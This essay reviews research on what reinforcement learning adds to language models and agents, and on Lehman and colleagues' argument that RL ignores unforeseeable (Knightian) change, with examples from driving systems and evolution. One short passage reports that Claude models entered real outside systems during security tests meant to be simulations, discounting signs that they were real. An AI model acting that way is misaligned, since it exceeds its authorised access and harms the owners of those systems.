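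The training algorithm helps explain why new solutions are hard to come by. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are right, they get about 1.73 each and the wrong ones get −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of its groups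 of eight contain no right answer. An agent in the tree with one rewarding state faces the same difficulty, because it has to succeed by chance before it can learn how.

Cai and colleagues addressed this by using a stronger model to supply a few worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what the model being trained could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on the stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that reinforcement learning can build on a new idea once the model has one. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can find the idea, since the stronger model supplied it.

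A controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), found that reinforcement learning produced real gains in what models could solve within 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were difficult but within reach. This explains much of the disagreement between studies, because a study's result depends on which tasks it uses for training.

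Another early result was more favourable to reinforcement learning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) by Chu and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning on tasks whose rules or appearance then changed, including a visual navigation task. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped with the changes, whereas fine-tuned models tended to keep applying the rules from training. Some fine-tuning was still necessary to make the model's output consistent enough for reinforcement learning to work. These results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues, because a model can learn to apply existing abilities flexibly without gaining new ones.

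### Many steps instead of one answer

These experiments mostly concern a single written answer. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, asked whether the pessimistic result also holds for agents that gather information in steps. To name the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to find the director first, and only then can it write the second search. They trained a small model on 200 search questions by either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and counted how many of 100 problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts:

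| Type of problem | Base | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on the last type, but the numbers are small. The trained agent gained five problems of this type and lost one. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, it gained three and lost three, so several problems can change between solved and unsolved by chance. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts about half the time. The comparison with fine-tuning is more convincing, because the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine problems of the last type that the fine-tuned agent missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned agent solved.

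Zhu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for trained agents across four interactive benchmarks. Given enough turns, these agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. With few turns, their advantage shrank and sometimes reversed.

To find out why, the researchers put the base and trained versions of an agent in identical situations and graded their next actions. Training had improved the agent's recovery from errors more than its ordinary moves. The trained agent chose better than the base model in only 42.8% of situations in a game about crossing a frozen lake, and in 46.8% in a programming task. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the situation, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. After such a mistake, the trained agent went on to cross the lake 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the base model.

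Their analysis of probabilities also suggests how an agent can gain an ability without learning any new individual step. The base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained agent's individual actions, but gave the complete sequences a far lower probability than the trained agent did. Suppose a task needs 50 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts, while a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it in 36% of attempts. The first model could already do each step but would almost never complete the task, so for long tasks the distinction between adding abilities and sharpening existing ones matters much less.

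This matters in changing environments, where a failed action is often the first sign of a change. An agent that reconsiders after a failure is better prepared than one that repeats the same action. But all these studies used models far smaller than Astra, so they provide only indirect evidence of what reinforcement learning contributed to Astra's success.

Skill at recovery is also of little use when a mistake can't be undone, as in some financial and database operations. Zhu and colleagues worry about agents that rely on spare turns to repair careless moves. Rewarding each step accurately largely solved this problem on the frozen lake, where the value of every move can be calculated. Similar methods did not help on a tool-use benchmark, where those values can't be calculated. Zhu and colleagues instead vary the number of turns allowed during training, much as domain randomization varies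 friction, and this improved results under both small and large turn limits.

An agent may also be wrong about whether its mistakes have real consequences. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. The models had encountered evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it.

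## The argument that reinforcement learning leaves out unforeseeable change

The private games that GPT-6 Astra solved were new to the company that trained it, but their designers had made sure each one could be solved. An agent in an open world has no such assurance. A new kind of vehicle may appear on the roads, or thieves may invent a trick that no lockmaker has thought of. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning, as researchers usually define it, leaves out such events. They think this may explain why learned agents are still fragile in unfamiliar situations.

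### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that can't be measured. An insurer faces risk because it can estimate from past records how many houses will burn down this year, even though it doesn't know which ones. Knightian uncertainty concerns outcomes to which nobody can attach a probability, often because nobody has conceived of them. Lehman and colleagues quote an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have stated the probability of its invention, because describing the invention would have meant inventing the wheel.

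A lock that needs two keys at once presents Knightian uncertainty if neither the agent nor its designer has ever thought of that possibility. An agent can handle some other kinds of ignorance with probabilities. If a lock opens on some unknown fraction of attempts, the agent can estimate the fraction by trying. If one of three keys fits, it can start with a probability of one third for each. Lehman and colleagues call an agent robust to Knightian uncertainty if it succeeds in novel, unforeseeable situations or at least fails gracefully.

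### The argument in five premises

Their argument comes down to the following:

1. An open world keeps producing situations that nobody could have listed in advance or weighted by probability.
2. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over a specified set of environments.
3. Success in that set gives no assurance of success outside it, and optimizing hard for the set can make an agent more fragile elsewhere.
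4. Larger networks, more data and meta-learning can widen the set, but the designer still has to specify it.
5. Evolution has produced organisms that cope with the unforeseen, and it did so without any specification. It keeps generating varied ways of living, and time removes those that fail.

They conclude that the field overlooks robustness to the unforeseen, and that progress may depend on addressing it directly. Premise 5 matters because someone could accept the other four and still object that nobody can prepare for the unforeseeable.

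### Can an agent assign a probability to everything?

Some economists reject premise 1. Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote, thought Knight's distinction invalid because we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Leonard Savage gave this view a mathematical basis by showing that anyone whose choices among bets are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had probabilities. For example, I could offer you a choice between winning a prize if it rains tomorrow and winning the same prize if you draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If you have no preference when 30 of the balls are red, your probability of rain is 30%.

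The method requires someone to describe the event first, so nobody could have offered a bet on the two-key lock before thinking of it. An agent could still reserve some probability, say 1%, for "something I haven't thought of". If the yellow, blue and red keys then all fail, and the right key never sticks, this catch-all is the only hypothesis left, and the agent knows that something unforeseen has happened. But the catch-all makes no predictions, so the agent can't use it to decide whether to try two keys together, look for a fourth key or give up.

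A more ambitious reply is to assign a nonzero probability to every computer program that could be generating the agent's observations, as Marcus Hutter does in his theory of universal artificial intelligence. Some program describes each computable change, including the two-key lock, so no such change has a probability of zero. But no real machine can do this calculation. Premise 1 therefore still holds as a claim about agents with limited computing power, which includes every agent anyone will build, but it is weaker as a claim about probability itself.

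### What reinforcement learning leaves out over time

Premise 2 describes the usual practice of training an agent in one set of environments and then deploying it. It fits less well when an agent learns in the world where it acts. Q-learning doesn't need a list of possible worlds, and an agent that uses it can keep adjusting to whatever happens. But the agent can learn from a mistake only after making it. Lehman and colleagues also argue that several standard assumptions prevent reinforcement learning from accounting for long-term consequences.

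One is discounting, which leaves a distant reward with only a fraction of its full value:

| Discount factor | 1,000 steps away | 10,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | Practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent would accept a loss of 10,000 that comes 1,000 steps later for a gain of 1 now, because the loss is discounted to about 0.43. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps is less than two minutes. A designer can raise $\gamma$, but returns then vary more between attempts, which slows learning, and it becomes harder to tell which of thousands of earlier actions caused a result.

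Another assumption is that episodes don't affect each other. Suppose a delivery robot can save 1% of its time by turning sharply, but sharp turns wear out its motors after 5,000 deliveries instead of 20,000. If every simulated delivery starts with new motors, training will always favour sharp turns. The designer can correct this by carrying the wear over from one episode to the next, but only if they anticipate that the motors will wear.

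Averages over separate episodes also hide risks that accumulate. Suppose each episode is one delivery, and a policy wrecks the robot in 1% of them. The policy has a 99% success rate in training, where every episode starts with an intact robot, but a real robot that nobody replaces has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 deliveries. Many machines can also fail at once. If hundreds of self-driving cars run the same policy, a rare kind of weather that makes one of them fail may make them all fail on the same day.

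Lehman and colleagues also object to the assumption that every mistake is reversible, but only part of the field makes it. Some algorithms maximise average reward per step instead of discounted reward, which removes the horizon and gives the distant future full weight. For theoretical reasons, these algorithms often assume ergodicity, which rules out failures from which the agent can never recover. An ordinary discounted MDP can include a state in which the agent is destroyed and earns nothing ever again, but discounting gives that loss little weight when it is far off.

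Researchers can relax each of these assumptions. For example, LocoFormer keeps its memory after a robot falls, so it can use one attempt to inform the next. Lehman and colleagues grant that the field keeps finding such extensions, but object that nearly all of them require the designer to quantify a future that will differ in kind from the present. One extension lets the transition probabilities vary within bounds, but the designer has to choose those bounds, and bounds on existing probabilities can't describe a new type of road user.

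### The unfamiliar mushroom

For premise 3, Lehman and colleagues imagine an agent that decides which mushrooms to eat. In training, cap size and thickness are enough to separate the edible kinds from the deadly ones, and a neural network learns the boundary. Then the agent meets a new kind whose cap is close in size and thickness to those of edible kinds. The network will classify it by interpolating from the known kinds. Lehman and colleagues think it is probably rational to leave the mushroom alone, because it is new and a mistake would be fatal.

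Suppose a meal has a value of 1 and death a value of −1,000, so that eating is worthwhile only if the chance of poison is below about 0.1%. After thousands of harmless mushrooms with similar measurements, the network may estimate that chance at 0.01%, which favors eating. The agent gives death the right weight but errs by using a probability that holds only for the woods where it trained.

Training several networks and checking whether they disagree may not help. Networks tend to disagree where the training data leave the answer open, but they would probably agree about a mushroom whose measurements resemble those of many edible ones. Even if the agent recognises that the mushroom is new, it still has to decide what to do. Refusing to eat it is sensible if the agent has other food, but may be fatal if it is starving. Similarly, a car that stopped for every unfamiliar object on a motorway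 would be dangerous.

The changed lock, by contrast, called for experimenting. The agent did badly because it would not try a key it had no recent reason to try, even though a wrong key would have lost it only a few steps. An agent therefore needs to judge which experiments are safe enough to try, as well as detect novelty. The definition of an MDP does not rule out learning this. If new species, some of them deadly, kept appearing in training, a policy that freely tested unfamiliar mushrooms would lose reward. The mushroom example therefore shows only that training on a fixed set of species is insufficient, whereas premise 3 is about reinforcement learning in general.

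The other half of premise 3 is that optimization can add fragility. For example, an aircraft that carries just enough fuel for the trip is lighter and costs slightly less to fly. If every flight in the simulator lands on schedule, each litre of reserve fuel lowers the agent's reward, so the reserve gets closer to zero the longer the agent trains. An agent that stopped training early might have kept a reserve by accident. Lehman and colleagues compare this to the mortgage crisis of 2007, in which lenders optimized against a model where risky loans would not all default together.

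This effect occurs only when a safeguard has a drawback in training and no benefit there. When the training environments include emergencies, more training can make an agent safer. Earlier experiments show that optimization can make an agent more fragile but doesn't always do so. PPO's performance on new mazes fell as it trained longer on 50 levels, but LocoFormer's very long training on varied bodies helped a robot to walk on three legs.

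### Does broad training only move the problem to the designer?

Lehman and colleagues doubt that "learning to learn" accurately describes meta-reinforcement learning. In their caricature, the ideal agent identifies the kind of task it faces and then carries out a solution it has practised many times. It never has to learn a skill that training did not cover. By the same reasoning, a two-key lock has zero probability for an agent trained on single keys. Whoever designs the set of tasks therefore has to anticipate every kind of surprise.

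Language models challenge premise 4 more strongly. Nobody listed the situations that a large collection of text describes. People wrote about how they dealt with failed experiments, strange illnesses, lost luggage and new laws, mostly without thinking about training a machine. Lehman and colleagues accept that training on such text covers a great deal, probably including Knight's own work. But they argue that the ability to reason is not enough, since one can reason carefully while ignoring what one doesn't know.

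In 2025 they could cite the first ARC puzzles, which language models had until recently failed to solve, as evidence that these models struggle with tasks unlike their training data. By November 2026 several models had scored above 97% on the private games of ARC-AGI-3, which also test exploration. These results count against premise 4 as a prediction, because the agents worked out unexplained rules and goals from a small number of actions in games their developers had not specified.

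The results are weaker evidence against the claim that success in training gives no assurance. The games were deterministic and known to be solvable, and mistakes had minor consequences, so the games resemble the lock more than the mushroom. An agent can score 100% on them without having to decide whether an experiment is too dangerous to try.

A broader objection is that a large enough training set may leave little that is new in kind. Most inventions combine existing things, and an agent that has learned about bicycles, batteries and pavements can probably cope with the first electric scooter. I find this persuasive for much of ordinary life, but less so where other people respond to the agent. Suppose a model handles 99.9% of possible requests safely. It would fail on about one in a thousand random requests, but an attacker can search for those failures and use them repeatedly. Attackers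 also invent requests that no existing dataset contains, and deployed models change their own environment, for example by adding their own text to the web.

### Evolution's record

Lehman and colleagues contrast two strategies. Developers of learned agents mostly anticipate and train: they collect problems, add the variations they can think of, train one policy and deploy it. Evolution diversifies and filters. Each kind of organism amounts to a bet on how to survive, and the future removes the bets that fail. Lehman and colleagues attribute evolution's robustness to four things that work together:

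- A lineage has to persist, with no time limit after which its failures stop counting.
- Organisms spread into many different ways of living, so a single shock rarely eliminates them all.
- Each organism's adaptations create new problems for others, which test their robustness.
- Any part of an organism can change, including how it learns and which changes its offspring are likely to have.

Their main example is the zebra mussel. In the late 1980s it travelled in the ballast tanks of ships from Europe to the Great Lakes of North America, where none of its ancestors had lived. There it outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes.

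The obvious objection is that this record includes only survivors. Most species that ever lived are extinct, and stories about the stowaways leave out those that died in the tanks. If 1,000 lineages each have an even chance of surviving any given catastrophe, about one will be left after ten catastrophes. That lineage will have survived every catastrophe so far, but it will still have only an even chance of surviving the next.

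Selection does produce robustness if lineages differ in some lasting way. Suppose half of them survive each catastrophe with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5. At the start, an average lineage has a 70% chance of surviving. After five catastrophes, about 95% of the remaining lineages are of the sturdier kind, and the average chance of surviving the next one is 88%. No one has to predict the catastrophes for this to happen, but the same qualities must help each time. If the next catastrophe is different in kind, past survival may mean little, as with the trilobites, which died out after lasting for over 200 million years.

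Evolution also has no foresight. It lacks a discount factor only in the sense that an old weakness can always cause an extinction later. Often life as a whole, or a large group of species, is robust while individuals die in enormous numbers. A taxi company can't accept such losses among its cars or passengers. Premise 5 therefore shows that an unguided process can produce robust agents, and some animals, especially people, do handle novelty well within one lifetime, but it doesn't show that the losses would be acceptable in engineering. Lehman and colleagues don't recommend ordinary evolutionary algorithms either, since most also search for the best solution to a fixed problem and soon lose their diversity.

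### Driving systems that changed countries

Lehman and colleagues propose a test case in which a self-driving policy trained only in the US is moved to the UK with no further training. They wrote that this seemed "exceedingly ambitious", although people regularly manage the change. Two companies have now taken driving systems across the Atlantic.

Wayve, a British company, went in the opposite direction. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that Wayve's model did poorly when it first drove in the US, with no American data. It improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of local driving, and 40-fold after another 400 hours. Wayve collected the 500 hours over eight weeks, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, made the journey that Lehman and colleagues described. Waymo (2026) says that its staff first drove tens of thousands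 of miles on London roads manually, which allowed it to train the system in a simulated London.

| Move | Local data used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wayve, UK to US | None | Poor performance |
| Wayve, UK to US | 500 hours | Comparable to its performance in the UK |
| Wayve, UK and US to Germany | None | Three times better than its first attempt in the US |
| Waymo, US to London | Tens of thousands of miles driven by people, plus simulation | Supervised autonomous driving announced in April 2026 |

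At an average of 15 miles an hour, 20,000 miles would take about 1,300 hours, so both companies used far more local experience than a tourist with a hire car. But the amounts are small compared with the experience the systems already had. Waymo's cars had driven 170 million miles in the US without a human driver. A careful company would collect local data even if its cars drove well without it, so Waymo's preparation doesn't show how its system would have done on the first day. The scale behind Wayve's "fivefold" and "40-fold" is unclear from the published account, so it's hard to judge how bad the first attempt was.

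The German result supports the view that variety helps. By then, Wayve's model had trained on roads in two countries, one that drives on the left and one on the right. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a larger test, in which one model drove in 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia without adjustment for any of them. Wayve had no earlier data for 14% of the cities, and only a little data from partners for another 47%. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which lists Wayve among its investments, says the count had passed 500 cities by 2026.

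This is impressive transfer, but it isn't the test that Lehman and colleagues proposed. The model's training data came from fleets in London, the San Francisco area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and later from more than 70 countries, so a new city in a familiar country is another example of a kind of environment it has trained on. The cars in the 90-city test also had human supervisors, and Wayve's account doesn't include how often they intervened.

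Human supervision isn't always a sign that the driving system is weak, however. When Wayve (2026) announced rides with Uber in London that September, the cars still had people behind the wheel. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) explains that the law required a driver because the cars were licensed as private hire vehicles. A permit for driverless services had been available since May, but the companies didn't use it.

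Driving in Britain after learning in America is a poor example of Knightian uncertainty, because the change is foreseeable. Engineers know that the British drive on the left, and they can list most of the other differences in advance and collect data on them. These driving systems have shown that adapting to foreseeable change takes less local data than one might have expected. Evidence about unforeseeable change would have to come from how they handle events on the road that nobody in any country has filmed. Lehman and colleagues give milder examples, such as a car encountering traffic lights carried on the back of a trailer.

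### Systems that keep producing novelty

If no designer can list every surprise, perhaps a machine can go on inventing them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define what this would require. An observer studies a system's products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the error in the observer's prediction of product $T$ after studying the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

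- **Novelty.** However much the observer has studied, less predictable products always lie ahead. For every $t$ and every $T > t$ there is some $T' > T$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$.
- **Learnability.** Studying more of the past always makes a later product easier to predict, so $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t < t' < T$.

A television that shows random static fails on novelty, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the static there is nothing more to discover. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, it fails on learnability, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

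Existing systems meet both conditions only for a while. DeepMind's AdA, which trained on billions of generated tasks, kept acquiring surprising abilities for about a month before progress levelled off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, must stop once its agents can handle every terrain its encoding allows. In both cases, the limit comes from the range of tasks the designer's encoding can describe, as premise 4 would predict.

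Hughes and colleagues propose using large pretrained models to reduce that limit. A model trained on fixed data is not open-ended for an observer who can model the data, but it has learned a good deal about what people find interesting. It could propose tasks, vary earlier solutions and select results for further work, while experiments supply facts missing from the training data. They also warn that such a system would be hard to direct, because its outputs are unpredictable by design, and that people might become unable to understand those outputs.

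This would probably give agents much broader training, but the learnability condition excludes the worst surprises. A system that meets it produces novelty that the past prepares an agent for to some extent, whereas a Knightian shock can be more like the switched channel. An agent trained on learnable novelty may acquire general habits that help with such a shock, like caution and a willingness to revise its theories, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

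### Games whose rules change without warning

*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes testing AI on games that change in unforeseen ways. The transitions, the rewards and the sets of actions and observations can all change abruptly at any point. For example, a chess rook might suddenly start to move like a bishop. More drastically, the players might have to switch from backgammon to draughts with whatever pieces remain.

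One proposed benchmark has two stages. An agent that has learned standard chess first faces variants that may have random starting positions, larger boards or new pieces. It then has to play poker or backgammon after only five to ten demonstration games. The organisers provide no simulator, so the agent can't search through future moves.

Changing the rules during play would test whether an agent gives up a rule that used to work, which ARC-AGI-3 mostly doesn't test. The second stage is now a weaker test than it was when proposed. Poker would be new to an agent that had only played chess, but a language model has read thousands of pages about it. The proposal also names its games, so developers could prepare for them, and the organisers would have to keep inventing new changes in secret.

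### Revising the assumptions

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) trace the difficulty to three habits of thought. Researchers have a standard model of the environment, the MDP, but none of the agent. They treat learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution. They also accept the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Abel and colleagues want researchers to drop the first two habits, use the reward hypothesis only with its limits in mind, and study learning as adaptation that never ends.

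This proposal fits the changing lock better than a search for one best policy does, but it is a research programme rather than a method. Abel and colleagues ask how to evaluate an agent when there is no best solution to compare it with. Dynamic regret can be used when the best policy at each moment is well defined, as it is for the lock. After a change nobody had conceived of, an experimenter may not know what the best available policy would have been.

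*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) proposes that adaptation consists of two processes. One improves performance on a known objective and deals with known unknowns. The other searches for novelty without an objective, and what it produces may prove useful when something unforeseen happens. The paper draws on theories in which patterns of brain activity copy themselves, vary and compete, so that something like evolution could occur within a single lifetime.

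They also argue that survival is a threshold to stay above rather than a quantity to maximise, and that no single reward can express this exactly. Suppose a forager may run at most a 5% risk of death. It rejects a rich feeding ground with a 10% risk and chooses a poor but safe one. If it instead tosses a coin between them, its risk is exactly 5% and it eats better than by always staying safe, so adding an unacceptable option has improved the plan. This can't happen when an agent maximises expected reward, because a mixture of two options is never worth more than the better one.

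Reinforcement learning can accommodate part of this. Constrained methods such as CPO, which Coursey and colleagues tested on damaged robots, limit the expected total of a chosen quantity separately from reward. Such a limit protects against an unforeseen change only if the quantity still matters after the change. For example, a required fuel reserve helps in many emergencies that nobody listed, but a limit on tilting one particular mug helps in few.

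Lehman and colleagues suggest several ways to add the second engine to ordinary training. A language model could invent unusual situations and edit the simulator's code to include them, though they concede that this would still train policies only for anticipated changes. Researchers could also train many policies that solve the same task in different ways and discard those that fail on unusual tests. In the grid, one policy might always fetch the yellow key while another carries every key it finds to the door. Both policies open the old lock, but only the second has a good chance of opening the new one.

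The second policy is slower in the meantime because it carries extra keys. The method can also filter policies only if some of them fail. In evolution, the failures are organisms that die, but a robotaxi company would have to get them from a simulator, where someone again decides what can go wrong.
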